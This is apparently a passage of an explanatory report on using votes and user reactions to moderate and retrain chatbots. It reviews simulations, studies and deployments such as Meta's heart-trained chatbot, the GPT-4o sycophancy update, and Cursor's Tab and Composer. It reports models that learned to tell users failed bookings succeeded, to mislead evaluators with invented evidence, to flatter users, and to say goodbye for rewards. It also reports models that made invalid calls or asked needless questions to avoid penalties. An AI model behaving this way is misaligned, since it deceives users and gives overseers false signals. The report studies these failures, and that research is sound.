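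Minority views can lose even when most voters try to be fair. Suppose two answers to a contested question are equally good, and 60% of the community agrees with the first while 40% agrees with the second. Voters upvote a good answer 90% of the time if they agree with it and 40% of the time if they don't. The first answer gets 70% upvotes and the second gets 60%. If voting is unlimited and answers are removed when their score reaches −3, the majority's answer has an 8% chance of removal and the minority's has a 30% chance.

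Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec looked at how people who voted on a comment on the news sites had voted on each other's comments during the previous month. Voters were most clearly split into rival camps when a comment had about as many upvotes as downvotes. A score near zero may therefore mean that one group values an answer and another rejects it, rather than that everyone finds it mediocre.

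A downvote is weaker evidence of a mistake when readers dislike the correct answer. In the invented laboratory chatbot example, voters downvoted only 20% of right answers, so three downvotes in a row raised the chance that an answer was wrong from 2% to 36%. If voters had disliked the truth and downvoted 50% of right answers, the same three downvotes would have raised it to only about 3%. An operator could have experts check a sample of answers on each subject to estimate these rates, then require more downvotes for removal where correct answers are unpopular.

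### Separate buttons for separate complaints

Another fix is to replace the single downvote with three buttons labelled "wrong", "unhelpful" and "I disagree". Only "wrong" votes would count towards removal. The developer could use "unhelpful" votes to find answers that need clearer writing, and the page could show how many people disagree without moving or hiding the answer. An accurate answer that three readers dislike would then stay up, as long as they don't press "wrong".

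Voters may not judge the different qualities of a reply separately. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, participants rated replies on several scales, and the ratings for satisfaction, helpfulness and transparency rose and fell together. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of how ethically appropriate a reply was, while whether the user meant harm explained only 0.04%. Cheng, Lee and colleagues also found that flattery raised ratings of both quality and trust, although they asked about each separately. Someone who dislikes an answer's conclusion may sincerely believe that it is wrong and downvote it for that reason.

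LessWrong members can vote on a comment's karma and separately on whether they agree with it. Comments with high karma and low agreement are the ones to examine, because a single downvote button could have hidden them. If experts judged a sample of those comments to be sound, this would support using separate buttons on a chatbot. Even then, first-time visitors to a chatbot, unlike forum regulars, would not have had time to learn the difference between the two votes.

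An operator can compare one downvote button with three in an A/B test, and have experts check the answers that each version would have removed. The three-button version should be better if a smaller share of its removals are mistakes and it still catches most of the wrong answers. The test would need a lot of traffic, because at MDN's voting rate 1,000 answers would bring in roughly ten unfavourable votes, or three or four for each button.

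A small community may learn more by asking anyone who presses "wrong" to mark the faulty sentence or describe the error. An expert can check one specific complaint without waiting for more votes. Specific complaints like these have worked at least occasionally on Stack Overflow. In 2011, someone who wanted a simple way to encrypt text in Java accepted an answer that recommended DES, which is insecure. Other users explained the flaw in the comments, and in 2013 one of them posted a secure alternative.

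## Controlled experiments on models trained on users' reactions

The operator of a live chatbot can see which answers users liked, but usually can't tell how many of those answers were right. In a simulation, researchers know the true outcome of every task, so they can count how often users approved of a failure, train a model on those reactions, and measure whether it gets better or worse.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran controlled experiments on small language models over up to a year of simulated use. Each day, a model worked through 30 tasks. A simulated user reacted to each attempt, and a judge decided whether the attempt was good enough to learn from. Each night, the software fine-tuned the model on the accepted attempts, and the updated model did the next day's tasks. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, which differed mainly in the judge.

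### Five ways to decide what counts as success

Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model reads a shopping request, searches for a product and buys it. WebShop scores each attempt by how well the purchase matches the request. On 50 exam tasks that never appeared in training, the model averaged 13 points out of 100 at the start. The table shows the five judges and the average exam score after 14 days:

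| Judge | How it decides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Uses WebShop's own score, which no real operator would have | 63 |
| Stated verdict | Applies a fixed rule to the type of reaction the user gave, so it never misreads one | 42 |
| Reaction reader | A second model, which stays the same throughout the run, reads the request and the user's reaction but never sees the result | 40 |
| Self | The model in training reviews its own steps and purchase | 27 |
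| Self, with the user's words | The same, but the model also reads what the user said | 23 |

The reaction reader's score comes from a second experiment with the same simulated user. A model with no training at all scored 14.

The models that judged their own work improved quickly at first. After a week, these "self" runs averaged 55 points, compared with 62 for runs trained on the true outcome, but every "self" run then declined. In five longer runs, models that judged themselves and read the user's words peaked at 52 points around day 6 and ended the year at 5. A model trained on true outcomes still scored 61 after a year.

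These scores mostly measure the simple skill of finishing a purchase. The model bought something in only 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes. Its purchases matched the requests no better than before. When a run collapsed, the model had stopped buying. A domain chatbot can already finish an answer, so it might not gain or lose as much from a little training.

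### Polite thanks for a failed attempt

In the first experiments, the simulated user reacted plainly to each outcome. Kongsilp then wrote a more realistic user, who sometimes gave up politely, replied vaguely or moved on without comment. A new version of the reaction reader was trained on about 48,000 reactions labelled by a larger model, but three of its five runs still collapsed after the first night.

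One shopper, for example, wanted men's loafers for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reaction reader gave the thanks its top score, so the failed attempt became training data. One to three such mistakes brought each of the three runs down to 3 points or less by the next day, and none recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57. Real users may reward politeness similarly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of a production chatbot typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when friendly goodbyes are common.

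The third version of the reader first checks whether each reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores only those that are. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This comparison favours the third version, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the failure and put a nearly identical example in its labelling guide. The third version also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70% for the second.

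After 14 days, four of the five runs with this reader scored 53–60 points, close to the true-outcome runs. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single example of politely giving up. The other four fell to 36–44 points by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although only 2–10% of their training examples were failures.

Those four runs got about two lessons a day and the true-outcome runs got about 20, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether having fewer lessons caused the gains to fade. Runs in an earlier experiment had even fewer lessons and kept their gains, though that experiment ended on day 14, before the fading began in these runs. A community chatbot that gets only a few clear votes a day could also lose its gains, so its operator should keep testing the retrained model for months and keep a copy of the original.

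### How much damage mistaken lessons do

Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on the final exam. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean this always held. The correlation probably overstates the harm from bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed can only produce more failures. Without the true-outcome runs, it was −0.61.

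The first night gives better evidence because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reaction reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 points or less. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 points or more, and the one that ended lower had never learned from anything.

These runs had at most six lessons on the first night, so a single failure could make up most of the training data. Waiting for a larger batch should reduce that risk, but waiting for five new lessons wasn't enough. Two of five runs still collapsed when Kongsilp tried this and gave each lesson equal weight.

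### When users can't see the outcome

WebShop's simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk. The customer sees the conversation but not the company's database, so a customer who asks to cancel a flight can't see whether the cancellation went through.

The reaction reader classified these customers' reactions correctly, since their thanks were clear and sincere. But in 80% of the conversations it accepted for training, the model had failed the task and the customer had thanked it anyway. Choosing conversations at random would have done about as badly. Before training, the larger model (1.7 billion parameters) failed 75% of the airline tasks and 89% of the retail tasks in the exam.

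After 30 days of training on these reactions, the larger model's success rate across all exam tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The gap was clearest on airline tasks, where the true-outcome runs ended at 35% and the runs trained on reactions averaged 2%.

The models in the true-outcome runs may have got worse at other tasks because about three-quarters of their lessons were airline tasks, which the small models found easier. A domain chatbot could become narrower in the same way if most of its upvotes are on easy questions.

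### Models that exploit what users miss

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to take advantage of what users can't see. They used KTO to train an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

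The researchers then had another LLM filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings, but it started to talk users out of making them.

In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Spot checks could miss the problem too, because a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of the vulnerable users.

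At about the same time, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a milder form of this problem with real people. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Human evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. Training raised the share of answers they judged right by 9.4 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after.

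The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a similar test on programming, evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code, but they too accepted more wrong answers from the model after it was trained. Access to the source isn't enough if checking it takes longer than a voter is willing to spend.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later tested a remedy in *RLHS*. They trained a shopping assistant that could see product details its simulated users couldn't. When users rated the conversation before learning how their purchase turned out, training on those ratings raised their satisfaction but lowered the value of what they bought, until they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the assistant told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

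The researchers then showed users a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. During training on these ratings, satisfaction and the value of the purchases both rose. An LLM played the user in these experiments, but Liang and colleagues also report that the method improved both measures in a study with human participants.

### Feedback from real conversations

Users often explain in their next message what they wanted from a chatbot's reply, which makes that message a source of implicit feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to train models on such messages. They took conversations from Chatbot Arena and from WildChat, a collection of chats whose users shared their logs in return for free access to a chatbot.

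They first used KTO to encourage replies that users had praised and discourage those that had drawn complaints, with mixed results. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. It wrote one set after reading the complaint and the other from the original request alone. The table shows how two older 7-billion-parameter models scored after fine-tuning on each set from WildChat, with higher scores better:

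| Test | Model | Answers written without the complaint | Answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench | Vicuna | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildBench | Mistral | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions with follow-ups, but lowered them on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. With Chatbot Arena conversations, training on complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, while on MT-Bench one model improved slightly and the other didn't change.

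Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions closely.

A complaint may also reflect the user's prompt more than the model's answer. For example, a user might ask for a plot without mentioning axis labels, then complain that they're missing. In the Chatbot Arena logs, prompts that led to complaints were of lower quality on average than randomly chosen prompts, but in WildChat they weren't. Praise was unreliable too, because some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

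Some of the noise came from GPT-4o-mini, which classified each message as praise, a complaint or neither. Its labels matched the researchers' own only 55% of the time on full conversations.

### Can a model find its mistakes without users?

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback is more useful than these results suggest. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions and had an LLM insert errors. For example, it could change a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. They then asked other models to improve the answers, with or without feedback.

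Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with feedback on how to fix them. In a smaller test, it fixed 89.7% when told only that the answer was wrong, as a downvote might indicate. An explanation therefore increased the share of errors fixed by nearly three times as much as a bare verdict did. With real feedback from logged conversations, the share of complaints the model resolved rose from 70% to 89%.

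An LLM judge often missed the improvement. When only the answer written with feedback fixed the inserted error, the judge preferred that answer 55% of the time. On real conversations, the figure was 34%. Liu and colleagues also used an LLM to score their models, so their tests may have underestimated how much the models learned from the complaints.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of single answers and didn't retrain a model. In the tests with inserted errors, the feedback was correct by design. On real conversations, they measured whether the model had dealt with the complaint, not whether the complaint was justified. Their results show that accurate feedback is useful but don't show how often users give it.

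### Learning from only part of a comment

Two other studies from 2026 did retrain models on real conversations, with modest gains. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) sorted the parts of each comment into three types. A fix is something every good answer to the original request needs, such as a corrected fact. A refinement is optional, such as an analogy that a particular user would like. The third type, such as an unrelated new request, gives the model nothing to learn. An 8-billion-parameter model classified 19% of the parts as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as neither.

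They trained one small set of added weights on the fixes, to change the model's usual answers, and another on the refinements, to decide when an answer needs refining. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by about 4 points to 69.7%. When they instead used both fixes and refinements to change the model's usual answers, it scored 67.6%. The result supports treating "this is wrong" and "I'd have liked an example" as different kinds of feedback.

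Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used the next message without sorting or scoring it. Their method compares how likely the model is to write each token of its reply with and without having seen that message:

signal = log [P(token | conversation, next message) / P(token | conversation)]

Training makes a token more likely if the signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only a yes or no. Given the complaint, the model is less likely to write the extra words, so training discourages them. If the user instead moves on to an unrelated question, the signal is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

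After training on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval and from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When trained on a random sample of conversations instead, it reached 84.5% on IFEval but fell slightly on maths and coding, and its MMLU-Pro score barely changed. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that training on users' messages could also reward evasive or misleading replies.

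The model that Li and colleagues trained on real feedback also got better at following instructions but did not improve on MMLU-Pro. Users can easily see whether a reply followed their instructions but often can't tell whether a fact is right, which may explain the difference. The conversations also contained few questions like those in MMLU-Pro, which may be another reason.

### How far the simulations apply

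Simulated users can make feedback look more useful than it is. Li and colleagues classed a user's first feedback on a task as fully usable if it was relevant, specific, supported and possible to act on. In their logs, the first feedback was fully usable in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of tasks with real ones. Matching the types of task narrowed the gap only slightly.

Simulations can also exaggerate the dangers. Kongsilp chose how often shoppers would give up politely, and that choice affects how many runs collapse. Williams and colleagues decided which users would reward harmful advice, so their experiment shows what a model can learn from such users but not how common such users are.

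Small models also fail more often, which leaves more failures for users to approve. Before training, Kongsilp measured how often the reaction reader found approval after successful and failed tasks. The table applies those rates to two invented chatbots, one that is right 20% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time:

| Type of task | Approval after success | Approval after failure | Failures among lessons, chatbot 20% right | Failures among lessons, chatbot 90% right |
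|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50% | 6% | 32% | 1% |
| Airline | 6% | 30% | 95% | 36% |

The approval rates are rough because the reader found only 34 approvals in 292 conversations. But they show that a more accurate chatbot would learn from far fewer failures than Kongsilp's models did. Higher accuracy doesn't remove the problem when users approve of failures more often than successes, as they did on airline tasks. At those rates, failures would make up 10% of the more accurate chatbot's answers but 36% of the answers it learned from.

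The largest model in these training experiments had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models available in 2026. Williams and colleagues trained it alongside smaller models, and it also learned harmful behaviour. Kongsilp leaves open whether larger models would judge their own work more reliably. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but readers may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

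### Could the voter have known?

Before using a vote to train a chatbot or remove an answer, an operator should ask whether the voter could have known if the answer was right. For a chatbot about AI safety, that depends on what the vote is about:

| What the vote is about | What the voter would need | How the operator could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply answered the question | Only the reply | Train on votes from any user |
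| Whether a link leads to the paper it names | A click on the link | Count votes from users who opened it |
| Whether the reply describes the paper correctly | Enough time to read the paper, and often some expertise | Ask someone who knows the paper |
| Whether a forecast about AI will come true | Knowledge of the future | Don't treat votes as evidence of accuracy |

The operator can sometimes help voters judge better by asking for votes after they have tried the answer. A programming chatbot could ask after the user has run the code, and a tax chatbot could ask again after the tax office has accepted the return. Fewer people would reply to a later request, so the operator would still have to allow for self-selected voting.

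An operator can also check how much voters know about each subject. An expert could pick 50 right and 50 wrong answers on a subject such as AI timelines. The operator could then show them to similar groups of readers and compare the shares of upvotes. If the right answers get a much larger share, votes are useful evidence of accuracy on that subject. If the shares are equal, the operator shouldn't use votes to decide which answers are correct, but can still use them to choose between two accurate answers.

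## Chatbots in use that were trained on reactions

Several companies have trained chatbots and coding tools on real users' reactions and published the results. Most compared the new model with the old one in live A/B tests, so their findings don't depend on the design of a simulated user. But these tests mainly counted reactions, and only some of the companies also checked whether the answers got better.

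### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions from users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies.

The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted which new users would stay. If a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. This doesn't show that better replies kept people coming back, since people who enjoy chatting to an AI may both give more hearts and return more often.

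The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million replies, labelling each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. A reply without a heart therefore counted as a negative example, even if the user had got the right answer and left. To give the model enough positive examples, they raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10%.

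That step inflates the model's predictions, because it makes the odds of a heart about 111 times higher in training than in real use. Without a correction, a prediction of 50% would mean a real chance of about 0.9%. An operator would have to convert such a prediction before comparing it with a display threshold.

Users also give each heart to a single answer, not to one of a preference pair. To see whether this matters, Han and colleagues split up the pairs in a public dataset and trained a reward model on single answers labelled good or bad. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a model trained on the intact pairs. This is encouraging for communities that collect only thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

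Finally, they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three used a reward model for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and one for safety, with a weight of 0.3, both based on the judgements of expert annotators. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of them, and each version answered at least a million prompts:

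| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The smaller rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

The helpfulness scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, in which only differences between scores are meaningful, so a "16% drop" is not very informative. A difference of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply roughly 56% of the time, and a difference of 0.07 means about 52%. The losses were modest, but they grew with the weight given to hearts.

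Like Chatbot Arena's voters, the heart model scored refusals low, even valid ones. The researchers tried using a safety classifier to filter such examples out of the training data, but this barely reduced the bias, so they left the examples in and relied on the safety reward to compensate. It did so only partly, as safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point.

### Saying goodbye to get a heart

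Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When one user kept typing gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts kept wishing them a fantastic day and saying goodbye.

This is reward hacking, because a farewell raises the number of hearts without making the conversation more useful. Han and colleagues saw repeated farewells only in the version with a weight of 0.3. But even at a weight of 0.1, the share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled, and replies from both versions contained roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original's. A follow-up question may be what a newcomer who asks a vague question about AI risk needs most.

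Training on hearts also made the chatbot more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed the length of its replies. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, which are not what people use a tax or programming chatbot for.

The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. That should allow "bye" when the user is leaving and discourage it otherwise, but they didn't test the idea.

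### Why predicting hearts isn't measuring quality

Before the live test, the researchers checked whether the reward model could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. They used it to score the replies of ten versions, none of them trained on hearts, to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts in Meta's earlier live tests. Even with only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, so Meta can predict fairly reliably before a release whether hearts will go up or down.

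This result compares predicted hearts with actual hearts, so it can't show what hearts measure. If users gave hearts only for a cheerful tone, a model could predict hearts perfectly without measuring accuracy at all. Han and colleagues found that Meta's reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and they warn that on its own it would mainly favour a positive tone. In the live test, the version that got the most hearts had the lowest helpfulness score.

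### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so much that the company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had likely amplified the problem. Memory made the effects worse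 in some cases. OpenAI didn't report the effect of each change separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the user ratings.

Meta's experiment shows that adding a new signal can weaken an existing one even if the existing one's weight stays the same. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 in all three versions. But when the researchers added hearts with a weight of 0.3, the total weight rose from 1.0 to 1.3, so helpfulness's share fell from 70% to 54%.

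The update did well in OpenAI's usual pre-launch tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training on thumbs ratings has taught a model to flatter people into pressing thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement.

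Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the decision in more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the update and were more likely to come back daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found that the update felt off. The article also reports that OpenAI's staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, which puts more of the blame on user feedback than the company's published explanation does.

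### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI promised that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more attention to the impressions of hands-on testers, and in some cases let users volunteer for an early trial.

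Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it uses feedback, without saying how. It was also developing better measures of ChatGPT's long-term usefulness, and it pays attention to whether people return. Return visits may be a weak safeguard against flattery. The withdrawn update reportedly did well on that measure, and in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people were more inclined to return to a flattering chatbot than to a critical one.

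OpenAI trained its next main model directly against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

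A model trained on a sycophancy score should do better on tests of the same kind, so outside evidence is useful. *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a Digital Trends article that draws on a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, mentions two independent studies. One found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the other found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. Neither study isolates the effect of changing how OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

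OpenAI continued to learn from user reactions. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that decides which model should answer each question. OpenAI trains the router on how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and measured correctness.

### Different signals from the same conversations

An older study, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the developer's choice of reaction matters. It used 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, gave to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. The study looked for implicit feedback in what users did next, such as whether they wrote back, how much they wrote and whether they sounded happy.

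For each of these signals, they trained a small model to predict it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 drafts of a reply, and the software chose the draft with the highest prediction. Paid workers compared the chosen replies with those of the ordinary BlenderBot, and an LLM judged whether each reply was controversial or unfriendly. In the table, the lead is the share of comparisons that the new reply won minus the share it lost, in percentage points:

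| Signal used to choose the reply | Lead over ordinary BlenderBot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User writes back | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 words and sounds positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| User writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

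Choosing replies that would get an answer made the chatbot more provocative, and the paid workers didn't like its replies any better. Choosing replies that would get a joyful answer halved the number of controversial replies. Choosing replies that would get a long answer produced the biggest lead in the workers' preferences but also made the chatbot less friendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that some users may have written back because the chatbot antagonised them.

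Using the write-back signal also raised the share of replies that asked the user for information from 32.5% to 47.5%, whereas Meta's later training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions. Both signals are plausible signs of satisfaction, but they had opposite effects on how often the chatbots asked questions.

BlenderBot was a small model by today's standards, so the percentages are only of historical interest. Developers still have to choose between signals, and the more pleasant one isn't always better. The researchers warn that avoiding controversy could prevent serious discussion. For example, an accurate answer about whether AI could cause human extinction is unlikely to get a joyful reply.

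### Coding tools and accepted suggestions

Coding tools get far more feedback than chatbots because programmers accept or ignore suggestions all day as they work. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company retrains Tab on accepted and rejected suggestions, with a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours.

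The reward has a display threshold built into it. Suppose the developers want Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance that the user accepts it is above t. They can give a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion, −t for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

This is positive only when p is greater than t. In Jain's example t is 25%, so the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. Cursor's actual formula is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion.

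The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about the same number as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones. This helps people who are trying to concentrate, but it doesn't show that the model had become better at writing code.

A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by helping less often. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) tested a filter that blocks suggestions users are unlikely to want. In small live tests, acceptance rates rose, but the tool completed a smaller share of the programmers' code. A domain chatbot could raise its approval rate in the same way by declining hard questions.

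Changes outside the model can affect rejections too. Microsoft trained a new model for GitHub Copilot on an LLM's grades, and used live tests to see which suggestions programmers accepted, dismissed and kept. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that the final version, with its new display software, reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10%, but this wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In another test, the model stayed the same but the editor stopped showing suggestions that the user had already ignored, and dismissals fell by 22%.

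### Learning from corrections

A rejected suggestion doesn't show what the programmer wanted instead. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's CodeBuddy on the code that programmers eventually left in place. When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, the software records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it collects whatever is now between those two pieces of text. An LLM then trims this to the part that would have been useful at the time of the suggestion.

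During five months of work on this method, the acceptance rate inside Tencent rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, though other changes over those months could have contributed. Among outside users, the rate was 25.0% for the model trained on conventional data and 37.6% for the one trained on corrections. The tool's share of all code written inside the company rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

The developers also filtered the corrections, removing code with syntax errors, passwords or malicious patterns so that the model wouldn't pick up users' bad habits. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code a programmer keeps may be a temporary compromise rather than the best solution. Programmers might keep the insecure Java fixes from Stack Overflow, for example, because they make the error go away.

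A community could use the same idea on a smaller scale by letting trusted members edit an answer instead of only voting on it. An edit takes longer than a vote, but it gives the developer a better answer to train on.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor also uses users' reactions to retrain Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, edits that stayed in the user's code increased by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

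Two problems came from gaps in how the developers calculated the reward. Composer often has to call other programs, for example to read a file. At first, the developers discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. The model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

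In the other case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

A domain chatbot could develop a similar habit if downvotes count against it but unanswered questions don't. It might then claim that its sources don't cover a difficult subject when they do. In Meta's training data, by contrast, a reply without a heart counted as a bad one, which penalised valid refusals. An operator therefore has to decide how to score replies that get no vote, and should track how often the chatbot declines to answer.

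### The case for training on users' reactions

The companies that use reactions have good reasons. Han and colleagues argue that annotators differ from users because annotators follow researchers' guidelines, while users know what they themselves were trying to do.

Reactions can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. They also argue that real users make cheating harder to hide. In a simulated test, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people who need working code will complain, and each complaint helps the developers find a fault in the reward.

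This argument is strongest when users can tell whether the answer worked, as programmers often can. The GPT-4o update shows another limit, because the reactions OpenAI counted before the launch were favourable and users' written complaints later revealed the problem. The most vocal users complained about the flattery immediately after the launch, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### Making votes one signal among several

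These cases suggest giving votes a limited influence on training and using separate checks to decide whether the new model is good enough to release. Take three invented drafts of an answer. A checker scores each for accuracy from 0 to 1, and a reward model predicts the share of voters who would approve:

| Draft | Accuracy | Predicted approval | Total with votes at weight 1 | Total with votes at weight 0.2 |
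|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but blunt | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| Accurate and clear | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.02 |
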